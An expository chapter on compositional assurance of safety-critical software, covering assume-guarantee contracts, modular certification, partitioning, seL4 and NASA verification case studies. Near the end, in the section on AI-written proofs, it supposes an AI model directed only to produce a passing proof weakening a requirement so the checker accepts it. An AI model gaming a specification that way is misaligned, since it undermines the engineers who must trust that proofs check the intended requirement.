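Contracts would solve the earlier problem of the capsule's parachute program, which needs an altitude less than 50 milliseconds old but had no assurance of getting one. Suppose the capsule has to base its decision to release the parachute on an altitude at most 100 milliseconds old, and the two suppliers agree on these contracts:

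| Program | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Sensor reading at most 10 ms old | Altitude at most 40 ms old when it reaches the parachute program |
| Parachute | Altitude less than 50 ms old on arrival | Decision within 40 ms of arrival |

The altitude program's guarantee of 40 milliseconds satisfies the parachute program's assumption of less than 50. The decision will therefore use an altitude at most 40 + 40 = 80 milliseconds old, which leaves 20 to spare. The contract for the pair assumes only that the sensor reading is at most 10 milliseconds old, because the altitude program's guarantee already satisfies the other assumption.

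Now suppose an updated altitude program takes up to 55 milliseconds. This breaks the parachute program's assumption, so engineers can no longer rely on that program to finish within 40 milliseconds. The parachute program might, for example, reject old altitudes and wait for fresh ones. An engineer who only added up the delays would miss this, because the total of 95 milliseconds still looks acceptable.

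A new component can safely replace an old one if its contract refines the old contract, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A parachute program that accepts altitudes up to 70 milliseconds old and decides within 30 milliseconds would qualify. A faster program that decides within 20 milliseconds but needs altitudes less than 30 milliseconds old would not, because the altitude program's contract does not guarantee altitudes that recent.

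*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract using two sets of behaviours. A is the set that meets the assumptions, and G is the set that meets the guarantees. By convention, G also includes every behaviour outside A, because a component need not meet its guarantees when its assumptions fail. Contract 2 refines contract 1 if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁. When two components are combined, the joint guarantee is the overlap of G₁ and G₂. The joint assumption contains every behaviour in which both assumptions hold, plus every behaviour outside the joint guarantee. The surroundings therefore only have to ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both components satisfy their contracts.

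Connecting components can narrow the conditions under which they work. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe a component that accepts any input from −2 to 2. Its output goes to a second component with stricter input requirements, so the pair accepts only inputs from 0 to 0.2. Engineers can also calculate the contract of a component that does not exist yet. Given the 100-millisecond requirement and the existing altitude program, a supplier would have to deliver a new parachute program that accepts altitudes 40 milliseconds old and decides within 60 milliseconds.

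Circular dependence causes trouble here too. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes software that calculates combined contracts. The software cannot combine two components if each one's output feeds the other and both make assumptions about their inputs. Its contracts do not specify which guarantee comes first, so there is no basis for an induction over time.

### Why correct operation is not enough

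Rushby's 2001 report, *Modular Certification*, examined whether assume-guarantee reasoning could support certification as well as verification, and concluded that in the most general sense it could not. The Concorde accident had shown that a failed part can affect an aircraft in a way that no interface describes. Also, nobody could certify the software for a thrust reverser (the doors that redirect an engine's exhaust forwards to slow a landing aircraft) without considering the reverser itself.

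Rushby therefore proposed a narrower approach, in which certifiers would still examine each piece of software together with the aircraft function it controls, but would rely on assumptions about the other software instead of examining it. For example, they could assess the thrust reverser's software without examining the engine controller's.

Verification shows that the two programs work together when both are working. A certifier also needs to know that neither will do anything dangerous when the other has failed, so the assumptions about each program must describe how it behaves after a failure. Designers of aircraft systems already plan for such failures. For example, a thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data are sound and recent, and does something safe if they are not.

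The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows what can happen when nobody writes these assumptions down. Rushby explains in *Modular Certification Research Activities* that its two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's motion, came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal speed, which produced a number too large for the software. When one unit failed, the flight control system switched to the other, which had already failed for the same reason. The flight control system then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and turned the booster nozzles as far as they would go, which destroyed the rocket.

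One unrecorded assumption was about the maximum horizontal speed, which an ordinary contract might have included. The other was that only a random hardware fault would make a unit report a failure, so two units were very unlikely to fail together. A contract that described only normal operation would have omitted both this second assumption and what a failed unit might send.

### Levels of guarantee

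Rushby's solution gives each component a normal guarantee and one or more abnormal guarantees, arranged in levels. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher levels are worse. Internal faults have severity levels too. The table shows how this might work for a much simplified engine controller and thrust reverser.

| Level | Engine controller guarantees | Thrust reverser guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engine under control, with regular thrust readings | Doors obey commands, with regular position reports |
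| 1 | Engine under control, but readings may stop | Doors stay shut, but reports may stop |
| 2 | Engine shuts down safely | Same as level 1 |

Suppose the engine controller loses a thrust sensor, which is a level 1 fault, and stops sending readings. The reverser now has no way to check whether it is safe to open the doors, so it keeps them shut and stops reporting their position. Both components are now at level 1. If the controller responds to the missing reports by shutting down the engine, it drops to level 2, so its minor fault has led to a worse one through its effect on the reverser.

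To exclude such domino effects, certifiers need to establish three things about each component:

- **Safe function.** The component performs its own job safely under every combination of faults it is supposed to withstand. An engine controller has to control the engine safely, whatever it promises to other software.
- **True guarantees.** Under the same combinations of faults, the component always delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
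- **Controlled failure.** If the component's internal faults are no worse than level i, and every component it interacts with delivers level i or better, then it also delivers level i or better.

True guarantees are a special case of controlled failure. In the example, the engine controller fails this check at level 1, and its designers would have to make it keep the engine running without door reports.

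The A340's fuel computers show why a component's guarantees must be true. The flight warning computer discarded the backup low-fuel signal unless both fuel computers had failed. It was in effect relying on a guarantee that any fuel computer that had not failed would deliver its own warning. Anyone who had written that guarantee down and tried to prove it would have had to consider a computer that was running but had lost its outputs.

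If every component passes the controlled-failure check, an induction over time like the one for the valves shows that no component falls below the level of the worst internal fault in the system. For 20 components with three levels each, 60 proofs replace tests of about 3.5 billion combinations. Each proof is harder than a test because it has to allow for everything the neighbouring components might do at that level or better.

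All this applies only to faults that somebody has allowed for. A component's fault hypothesis specifies the kinds and numbers of faults it has to withstand, including those of its neighbours. The most cautious hypothesis is that a failed neighbour might do anything, even send different false data to different components. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine. Some designs can withstand them, but many aircraft functions depend at least a little on others. For example, the thrust reverser may have to depend on the engine staying under control, which the engine's own certification has to establish anyway.

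### Partitioning in space and time

These proofs assume that a failed program can affect others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly, not by overwriting their memory or taking their processor time. A failed program may not stay within this limit, so partitioning enforces it from outside the program. Rushby requires that any effect on a healthy component be one that faulty components could have caused through their specified interfaces.

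On older aircraft, programs ran on separate computers, which kept them physically apart. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs them on shared computers, which saves space, weight and power but requires the operating system and hardware to keep them apart instead. Partitioning in space gives each program its own area of memory and blocks its access to the rest. Partitioning in time gives each program fixed periods on the processor.

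Suppose the altitude and parachute programs share a computer again, but with a fixed schedule that repeats every 100 milliseconds. The altitude program, which needs up to 30 milliseconds, gets the first 35. The parachute program, which needs up to 40, gets the next 45, and the last 20 are spare. A request that arrives just as the altitude program's window closes has to wait 65 milliseconds for the next one. The answer can then take up to 95 milliseconds, compared with 70 when the computer took requests in order.

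However, the old limit rose to 90 milliseconds when the parachute program grew from 40 milliseconds to 60, while the new limit stays at 95 even if the parachute program runs in an endless loop. The altitude program's timing is now composable, although its worst case is longer. Designers can usually avoid most of the wait by timing requests to arrive as the window opens.

ARINC 653, a standard first released in 1997 for aircraft operating systems, is an example of compositional design. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) explains that the standard fixes each partition's memory and time windows in advance, so that no two partitions share either. Processes inside one partition share memory, so a fault in one process can still damage another. Engineers therefore have to decide which programs to put in the same partition.

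Partitioning is harder on multicore processors because programs running at the same time compete for shared hardware such as caches and memory connections. Khelassi (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, warns that the resulting unpredictability complicates certification. The partitioning mechanism can also have flaws. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes the formal verification of a model of ARINC 653's communication services for multicore computers. The verification exposed two violations of the rule that information may pass between partitions only through permitted channels, and the researchers corrected both.

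### Time-triggered buses

Partitions on different computers also need protection from one another when they share a bus, the set of connections that carries their messages. A faulty computer might transmit constantly and keep the other computers' messages from getting through. On a time-triggered bus, each computer may send messages only in its own time slots, and a guardian device blocks its transmissions at all other times.

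This works only if the computers agree on the time. Their clocks drift, so the computers have to keep correcting them and ignore the clocks of computers that have failed. In the Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), a bus design used in the research behind Rushby's report, clock synchronisation depends on a list of which computers are working, and the list depends on synchronised clocks. Rushby points out that this circular dependency is harmless, because synchronisation in round t depends on the list from round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2.

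A bus of this kind should give healthy computers correct messages and correct time even if other computers, or some parts of the bus itself, have failed. This guarantee holds only for the kinds and numbers of faults in the fault hypothesis. Rushby thinks the algorithms are subtle enough to justify the effort of formal verification, which covers every possible behaviour and has to be done only once for each design.

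### One-way flow of control

Partitioning cannot help a program that is written to wait for another, like the sender in the earlier example that waits for an acknowledgement. Rushby's remedy is to design components so that none controls another's progress. Data can pass in both directions, but neither component should have to wait for the other. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz calls such interfaces "elementary".

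The receiver can then rely only on a weak guarantee, such as "this buffer may sometimes contain recent data". One common technique is for the receiver to set a value to zero after reading it, so that it can detect at the next read whether a new value has arrived. The receiver also needs a safe response if none has.

A program that never waits could read a value while another program is halfway through changing it, and get a mixture of old and new data. H. R. Simpson's four-slot protocol, published in 1990, prevents this by keeping four copies of the data. The writer can always find a copy that the reader is not using, so neither has to wait and the reader still gets timely data.

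### DO-297 and incremental certification

When Rushby wrote the 2001 report, committees of RTCA, a US aviation standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE were starting work on guidance for IMA. Rushby hoped the report would help them. The committees published their guidance in November 2005, as DO-297 in the United States and ED-124 in Europe. A standards catalogue still lists DO-297, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations* (2005), as the current edition.

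DO-297 relies on partitioning to keep independent functions from disturbing one another. It divides the work among the companies that supply the shared computers, write the applications, integrate the system and apply for certification. Each can earn the incremental acceptance described earlier. An FAA handbook explains why this division matters. In older systems, integration mostly meant compiling a program and loading it onto its own computer, but when functions share resources, the companies need to know what they have committed to one another.

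Compositional design mainly reduces integration testing. *AMC 20-170* (2018), guidance from the European regulator EASA, describes IMA systems as ones in which engineers do not integrate and verify all the software as a single set. Adding an application should therefore not require engineers to repeat every test on the others. EASA also adds its own guidance on configuration files, which deserve care because a mistake in the file that sets the time windows could undermine the partitioning even if no program changes.

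Rushby wanted a way to derive the safety of the system from accepted evidence. DO-297 only gives companies a way to reuse such evidence, so it falls short of certification by calculation.

### Modular safety cases

A system's safety argument can also consist of separate modules. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, propose this for integrated modular avionics (IMA), where one set of computers may support many arrangements of software. Writing a complete safety case for every arrangement would cost too much, but writing a case for only one would lose the flexibility IMA is meant to provide.

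Like a software component, each module of the safety case has an interface. The interface lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it uses, the context in which its argument holds, and the claims it needs other modules to support. It also names any specific claims, evidence or context the module takes from elsewhere.

For the capsule, engineers might argue in one module that the parachute opens in time, provided the altitude reading is less than 50 milliseconds old. In another, they might argue that the reading is at most 40 milliseconds old. To combine the modules, they first match the claim one module depends on with the claim the other supports. They then check that the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent, and that everything one module cites from the other exists.

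Matching the claims is easy here, but the consistency check could still fail. The altitude module might rely on tests of a capsule descending upright, while the parachute module has to cover a tumbling one. Bate and Kelly give the example of one module that treats two parts of a system as independent when another module's model shows they are linked. They acknowledge that such checks, though easy to describe, are hard to carry out because the modules may use quite different kinds of analysis.

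Once two modules fit together, engineers record the agreement in a contract. As long as the contract still holds, they can later replace the argument inside one module, or the evidence for it, without reopening the other. Bate and Kelly think that a complete safety case needs modules for effects that arise from combinations of components, as well as modules for individual components.

In *Assurance for Complex Systems*, Rushby and Shankar similarly say, crediting Kelly and Ibrahim Habli, that the argument for a system's safety may not divide along the same lines as the system. They suggest that designers in some fields can insist that it does. In their view, a good architecture supports the safety case by ensuring that components interact only in known and intended ways.

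### What remains to be tested

Each part of the method removes some tests and leaves other work in their place.

| Part of the method | Tests it can make unnecessary | What engineers still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee proofs | Many combinations of normal behaviour | Whether each real component meets its guarantee |
| Contracts | Retests of neighbours when a replacement refines the old contract | Whether the contracts cover every quantity that matters |
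| Levels of guarantee | Most combinations of failures | Whether real faults stay within the fault hypotheses |
| Partitioning | Interference between particular programs through memory or processor time | The partitioning mechanism, its configuration and any hardware still shared |
| Time-triggered buses | Most collisions between messages | The bus algorithms and their fault limits |
| One-way flow of control | Many cases of programs blocking one another | How each program handles old or missing data |
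| Modular safety cases | None directly, though they show which evidence a change affects | Consistency between modules and effects of the whole system |

Some of the remaining work serves many projects. To test a partitioned computer, for example, engineers can load a program that loops forever or tries to overwrite other programs' memory, then check that the other programs still run on time and keep their data intact. If the computer passes and its design does not change, they do not need to repeat the test for every pair of applications that will run on it. The evidence is stronger if they have also verified the partitioning mechanism mathematically, because a few test programs cover only some of the faults that could occur.

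Interactions through the plant still require an analysis of the whole system, because partitioning two programs cannot stop engine thrust from acting on the reverser's doors. Rushby says there is "no avoiding the need for holistic analysis here", although some of it may be routine. For instance, engineers have to work out that the reverser must not operate in flight and that its doors must not move while the engine is above idle thrust. They can then write these rules into the requirements for safe function and check each controller against them.

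## What compositional assurance has delivered

Engineers have used compositional methods to prove particular properties of flight software, to compare early spacecraft designs and to keep untrusted programs away from critical ones. These results fall well short of the vision in Rushby's NASA talk, in which certifiers would calculate a system's safety from its certified parts. In several of the projects, the proofs took little time, and engineers spent most of their effort deciding what to prove and what to assume.

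### Flight control software

NASA's Langley Research Center developed the Transport Class Model, which simulates a twin-engine airliner weighing about 113 tonnes. Two teams tried compositional verification on its control systems.

In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) studied the autopilot. It had no written requirements, so they began with 88 requirements based on federal aviation rules. Using Boeing 737 training manuals, they turned these into 20 more precise properties. They then used a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state a model can reach.

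The checker proved 11 of the properties directly, in about two seconds each. Three others concerned functions that the simulator lacked. The remaining six defeated the checker even with a limit of five hours, and two other checkers also failed. The team proved these six by dividing the work among components. For example, one of them was that the autopilot can make the aircraft climb at a chosen rate, which the team divided into four claims:

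- When the pilot selects flight-path mode, the mode logic switches on the flight-path controller.
- The mode logic keeps the altitude controller off unless the pilot selects altitude mode.
- The altitude controller sends no commands while it is off.
- The flight-path controller, while it is on, pitches the aircraft towards the chosen path.

The team proved each claim for a single component, then proved that the four together make the autopilot send the right pitch command. Whether the aircraft then climbs depends on the engines and the aerodynamics, which the proof did not model, so the team assumed that it does and aerospace experts confirmed the assumption. Twelve of the 20 properties needed assumptions of this kind.

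The project took about 3.2 person-months, and running the verification took only 0.2 of them. Choosing the properties, stating them precisely and working out the assumptions about physics took 1.25 person-months.

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) examines a design in which four computers check one another. If one computer fails and sends a command of zero, the other three multiply their commands by 4/3 to keep the total the same. The team wrote contracts for the whole system, each computer and three of the components inside it, with 32 guarantees in all. A laptop proved the system's contract from those of the four computers in 7 seconds, and a computer's contract from those of its components in 115 seconds.

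Finding guarantees worth proving was harder. One original requirement was that the aircraft should still handle acceptably after any two simultaneous failures, as rated on a scale that depends on pilots' opinions. The team could not express this mathematically, so they proved instead that the average command to each actuator stays within limits however many computers fail. This condition is necessary for the aircraft to be flyable, but not sufficient.

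Some of the requirements were also wrong. One required a computer to multiply an actuator's command by zero once that actuator's signal had failed, and another required it to multiply the command by one if its data link had failed. No computer can do both when both failures occur, but neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who translated them into mathematics had noticed. An automatic check of whether any component could satisfy the contract found the contradiction. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes trials of the same kind of check on this system, as well as on a medical infusion pump and a microwave oven controller.

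Such a contradiction can make a proof misleading. Engineers prove properties of the whole system by assuming that each component's guarantees hold. If two guarantees conflict after a double failure, those assumptions rule out the double failure, so the proof does not cover it.

In another case, a component's design did not meet its requirement. After discussion, the experts decided the design was right and changed the requirement. Backes and colleagues say this happened often. Each change may have been sensible, but agreement between requirements and design is weaker evidence when engineers have adjusted one to fit the other.

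### Assumptions that a computer works out

Brat and colleagues had to write their components' assumptions by hand, a step that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had already tried to automate. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, describes a tool that derives from one component the weakest assumption about its environment that guarantees a required property. The property holds in any environment that satisfies the assumption and fails in any that does not.

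Researchers tried a compositional verification tool on the software that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover. The developers suspected that two parts of the program could misuse a shared variable, but they could not produce an example. The tool reduced a model with 524 states to an assumption with seven. The assumption was, in effect, that the other part takes a lock before reading the variable and holds the lock until it has cleared the variable. The design did this, which gave the developers more confidence in it. However, the researchers had translated the design documents into a model by hand, so the result depended on that translation.

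The group later tried the tool on Remote Agent, the software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment. A task could achieve a condition it needed, such as a camera being on, but not record this until slightly later. If a fault switched the camera off between those two steps, the software would not interrupt other tasks that needed the camera. The compositional check found this error after exploring 2,142 states, while a check of the whole model would have needed 6,240. An earlier model-checking project had already found the same error after tests missed it.

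The saving can be larger in bigger systems. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) uses a learning algorithm that starts with a rough assumption and corrects it whenever a check exposes a mistake. The paper applies the algorithm to a model of software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several programs compete for shared resources, to check that a rover never drives and communicates at the same time.

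| Competing programs | Checking the whole model | Checking by components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.11 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 28 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 92 seconds |

Each extra program multiplied the time for the compositional check by about three or less, while the factor for checking the whole model grew from about 5 to 19. Compositional checking was slower on every model small enough for both methods, and became useful only when checking the whole model failed.

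The compositional method did not always work. On a model of a graphical user interface with five display programs, the compositional check of one property had not finished after 30 minutes, while checking the whole model took 1.5 seconds. The researchers expect the method to work best when components have small interfaces.

### Contracts in early design

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used contracts before there is any software to verify. Rouquette and colleagues used Pacti, the contract calculator described earlier, to plan a small spacecraft's approach to an asteroid. The spacecraft has to point its antenna at Earth, its solar panels at the Sun, its camera at the asteroid and its thrusters in the direction needed for each manoeuvre, and it can do only one of these at a time. The team wrote a contract for each task. For example, the contract for taking measurements states how fast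 the task may drain the battery and fill the data storage.

Pacti combined these into contracts for a sequence of 20 steps. The team then compared 200 versions of the spacecraft's capabilities with 100 sets of mission requirements. Only 244 of the 20,000 combinations, about 1.2%, were workable. Building the sequences took 98 seconds on a workstation, and the comparison took a little over four minutes. Each result applies to a range of power and data rates, while a simulation covers one set of values at a time.

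Pacti is this fast partly because it allows only linear constraints. This caused trouble in a second study, of a hypothetical aircraft's fuel system. The heat that fuel carries is proportional to its flow rate multiplied by its temperature, and Pacti cannot handle the product of two variables. The team therefore ran the calculation many times, each with a different fixed flow rate. Their results cover every temperature in the stated ranges, but only the flow rates they tried.

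Even so, the study was useful for choosing a heat exchanger. No single setting of fuel flow and cooling air worked at every altitude and thrust level with a fixed heat exchanger, but two pump settings seemed to be enough with an adjustable one. An engineer could learn this before ordering any hardware. Neither study compared its predictions with measurements, though, and Rouquette and colleagues recommend checking the spacecraft results against simulations.

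### The seL4 kernel

On a shared computer, partitioning depends on the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, designed a small kernel called seL4 and then proved that its code, written in C, behaves as its specification requires.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 27 for each verified line of C. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it.

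The project took about 25 person-years. In a set of slides, NICTA (2009) attributes 12 of these to verifying the kernel and 10 to developing general tools that later projects could reuse. It estimates that repeating the verification would take six person-years, compared with four to six for building a similar kernel by traditional engineering. The slides also include the developers' own comparison of the project's cost, $6 million, with the $87 million cost of evaluation at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard.

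The slides report that testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460, of which 160 were in the C code and about 150 each were in the design and the specification. The comparison unfairly favors verification, which took years, while debugging and testing took two months. But a test suite written from that specification would probably have contained the same mistakes as the specification.

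Researchers later extended the proof to the instructions the processor runs, and proved that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists what was still missing ten years after the original proof. Nobody had verified the start-up code, the proofs used a simplified model of the memory hardware and caches, and they did not rule out leaks of information through timing.

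seL4's best-known trial was in HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect military vehicles from hackers. One of the vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the trial, describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017 with a safety pilot who did not touch the controls. During the flight, the helicopter came under attack from malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

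The engineers rebuilt the security-critical parts of the helicopter's software and isolated much of the rest in "legacy" partitions, as Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale*. This is the most practical result of the compositional work so far, because few organisations could afford to prove millions of lines of old code correct.

This evidence is still more about security than safety. The kernel can stop a camera program from overwriting the flight controls, but it would run a badly designed flight control program exactly as written. The attacks were also a kind of test, so their failure shows only that those attackers did not get through by the routes they tried.

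### Promised savings

Rushby told NASA two stories about much larger savings. Getting car engines from one plant to work with gearboxes from another typically took months, but took only a few hours with the Time-Triggered Architecture. The time needed to add a second channel to a jet engine's digital controller also fell from months to hours with this architecture.

Rushby calls these anecdotes, and the slides give no company, date or number of projects. The saving is plausible, since a time-triggered bus removes many timing problems that engineers would otherwise have to find by trial and error. But the engineers have to agree on a message timetable before connecting anything. If the few hours do not include that work, part of the saving is only work moved from the end of the project to the beginning.

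NASA's estimate of the safety benefit is a projection. *Projected Impact of Compositional Verification on Current and Future Aviation Safety Risk* identifies, in a survey of aviation safety, 44 risks that compositional verification could affect, including system complexity and flight control software failures. This count indicates how widely the method might apply but does not estimate how many accidents it would prevent.

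### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version programming experiment with John Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, so certifying each component as safe does not make the system safe. Nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and how people operate it. Her examples of accidents in which no component failed include the loss of Mars Polar Lander.

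Rushby agrees with the premise. In the compositional strategy, a component's guarantee might cover timing or commands and need not cover safety. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis starts with dangers to the whole system and produces constraints on the behaviour of each controller and operator.

The disagreement is about what engineers can do once they have those constraints. If the constraints cover every interaction that matters, engineers can check the parts separately and need not analyse the whole system again after each change. But if the constraints miss an interaction, the system can fail even when every part passes. Leveson has good reasons to expect gaps, especially where people and organisations are involved. A contract can specify how quickly a pilot must respond to a warning, but the pilot may be tired or have learned to ignore it.

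The objection is strongest for properties that depend on the vehicle and its surroundings, as in the Concorde accident. It is weaker for a property such as seL4's memory protection, which engineers can define and prove without knowing whether the computer will fly a helicopter or drive a truck. They still need to analyze the whole vehicle to show why that protection matters.

### Ariane 5 and reused software

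Ariane 5 is a more specific warning, because its developers reused a component that had worked well on Ariane 4. The official inquiry board reported in July 1996 that the failed calculation was part of a program for aligning the guidance system before launch. The program served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.

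The developers had identified seven variables that could cause an error if their values became too large, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they thought physical limits or large margins made an error impossible, and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the requirements for the guidance unit did not include the new rocket's trajectory.

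In 1997, the computer scientists Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that the Ariane 5 error came from reusing software without a contract. If the code had stated the maximum value it could accept, engineers would have known what to check. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, replied that a written limit would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the rocket's trajectory. Garlington's point is fair, since the project had left the trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A contract would at least have made the assumption hidden in the old code explicit, so that somebody could question it.

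Testing the guidance unit with simulated signals based on the expected trajectory would also have found the problem, and the board concluded that engineers could have run such a test. Engineers also left the real units out of simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units already qualified. They therefore relied on evidence from Ariane 4 instead of testing the one assumption that had changed.

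### Bugs in verified systems

Even software with a complete proof can fail where it interacts with software without one. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs in three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data, although researchers had proved important parts of each system correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

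Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified program to the network and the file system. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools, which in one case could report a successful proof after the program that searches for proofs had crashed. The proofs all assumed that the connecting code, the specifications and the tools were correct.

This is a serious objection to the claim that verified software needs no testing, but a much weaker one to verification itself. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered, and such mistakes are common in unverified systems of this kind. The proofs also narrowed the search for bugs. A set of tests that the researchers built for the boundary between verified and unverified parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

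These systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to how many an aircraft manufacturer would miss. Their location is more informative, because it matches the gaps in the seL4 proof, which were also in start-up code and hardware.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators now accept some of the evidence that compositional assurance needs. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011 and recognised by the FAA, allows applicants to use mathematical analysis instead of some reviews and tests. This analysis counts as evidence that software meets its requirements, but applicants still have to run tests on the computer that will fly, because a proof about the code cannot show that the code and the hardware work together.

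Guidance 20-193 on multicore processors, which EASA issued in 2022 and the FAA in 2024, goes further towards composition. An applicant who shows that a processor reliably partitions both time and shared resources can verify each program and work out its longest running time separately. Without partitioning or some other protection against interference, the applicant has to test the programs with all the software running in its final configuration.

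The strongest example comes from smart card security. Evaluators can certify a card's chip, then certify a passport or payment program on that chip without evaluating the chip again. They check that the program follows the chip's conditions of use, and they still test the finished card. This is easier than certifying an aircraft because the certificate covers stated security properties rather than everything that could make the aircraft dangerous.

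None of these rules lets an applicant calculate the safety of an aircraft from its components' certificates. The final approval still covers the whole aircraft. Unlike at the time of Rushby's talk, applicants can now avoid repeating some of the work below that level, provided they have evidence that the parts do not interfere.

### Proofs written by AI

The effort of writing proofs has been one of the main obstacles to verifying more software, and language models are starting to reduce it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of these tasks were small compared with an operating system kernel, but models have improved considerably since then.

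Other researchers have used seL4 as a source of harder problems. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a system that searches for a proof step by step and retrieves related material from existing proofs. It tests the system on 223 seL4 theorems, using GPT-4.1 and two weaker models, all well behind the models available by late 2026. An attempt counted as a success only if Isabelle, the program that checks seL4's proofs, accepted the result, so a model can make any number of bad guesses without putting a false proof into the system.

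*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains how such proofs differ from ordinary mathematics. A typical theorem about software is written {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before program C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. The proofs also depend on large collections of intermediate results that developers built for one project, so a model has to find and use the right ones.

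These experiments measure how many theorems a model can prove, not how much work a complete project takes. The earlier case studies give a rough idea of how much of that work a model could save. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 12 of the project's 25 person-years, so a model that wrote all of those proofs could have saved almost half the work. In Brat and colleagues' autopilot study, running the verification and writing the compositional arguments took 0.45 of 3.2 person-months, or about 14%, so easier proofs would have saved much less.

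AI could also suggest requirements or check them for contradictions. But a proof checker cannot determine whether a requirement is the right one. Suppose the only requirement for a capsule's parachute is that it must never open unless armed. A program that never opens the parachute satisfies this requirement, and an AI model could prove that in seconds. An engineer would have to notice that nobody had required the parachute to open when needed.

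Fast proofs may make this problem worse. In the work by Backes and colleagues, experts discussed each mismatch before changing a requirement to fit the design. An AI model directed only to produce a successful proof could weaken the requirement without that discussion, and the checker would accept the result. The people responsible for the system therefore need to control the specification independently of the person or AI model writing the proof.

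### Testing the assumptions

In all these cases, some assumption remains that the proof cannot establish. The table gives examples and tests that could check them.

| What engineers proved or calculated | What they assumed | A test of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot sends the right command to climb | The command makes the aircraft climb | Fly at different weights and speeds, including with one engine shut down |
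| Commands stay within limits when flight computers fail | All the components run in step | Vary the clocks and delay messages on the real computers |
| A spacecraft's battery lasts through 20 tasks | Each task uses power within a stated range | Measure each task's power use in hot and cold vacuum |
| seL4 keeps programs apart | The start-up code and memory hardware work as modelled | Start the computer repeatedly and run programs that try to interfere |

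Tests like these can be much more efficient than waiting for the whole system to fail. Suppose an assumption breaks once in 1,000 hours, but causes an accident only once in every 10,000 times it breaks. Accidents then occur once in 10 million hours, and testers would need 30 million hours for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they monitor the assumption itself, they need only 3,000 hours for the same chance of seeing it break, and they can then correct the design before anyone is hurt.

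The monitoring can continue in service. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest using the assumptions their tool generates as runtime monitors. These would warn when a component's surroundings behave unexpectedly and could trigger a safe response. A monitor on Ariane 5's horizontal speed would have helped in flight only if it triggered a safe response, but in a ground simulation a warning would have been enough.

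These monitors and tests can check only the assumptions that somebody has written down, so engineers still need realistic tests of the complete system. When such a test exposes an interaction that no contract mentions, engineers can add it to the contracts and check whether the earlier proofs still hold.

Unlike ordinary testing, testing a contract also requires testers to record whether its assumption held throughout each test, and to count only the tests in which it did. The capsule's altitude program, for example, guarantees a fresh altitude only if its sensor reading is at most 10 milliseconds old. If the reading in a test was 12 milliseconds old, the result neither confirms nor refutes the guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether there is a sound general way to extend existing theories of testing to contracts. Until there is one, engineers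 can calculate how contracts combine more rigorously than they can calculate how much a set of passed tests supports a contract.

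## Learned components and AI models

Engineers now build many components by training them instead of writing them. They choose a general mathematical form, usually a neural network with thousands to billions of numbers called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A space capsule might use such a network to estimate its altitude from camera images.

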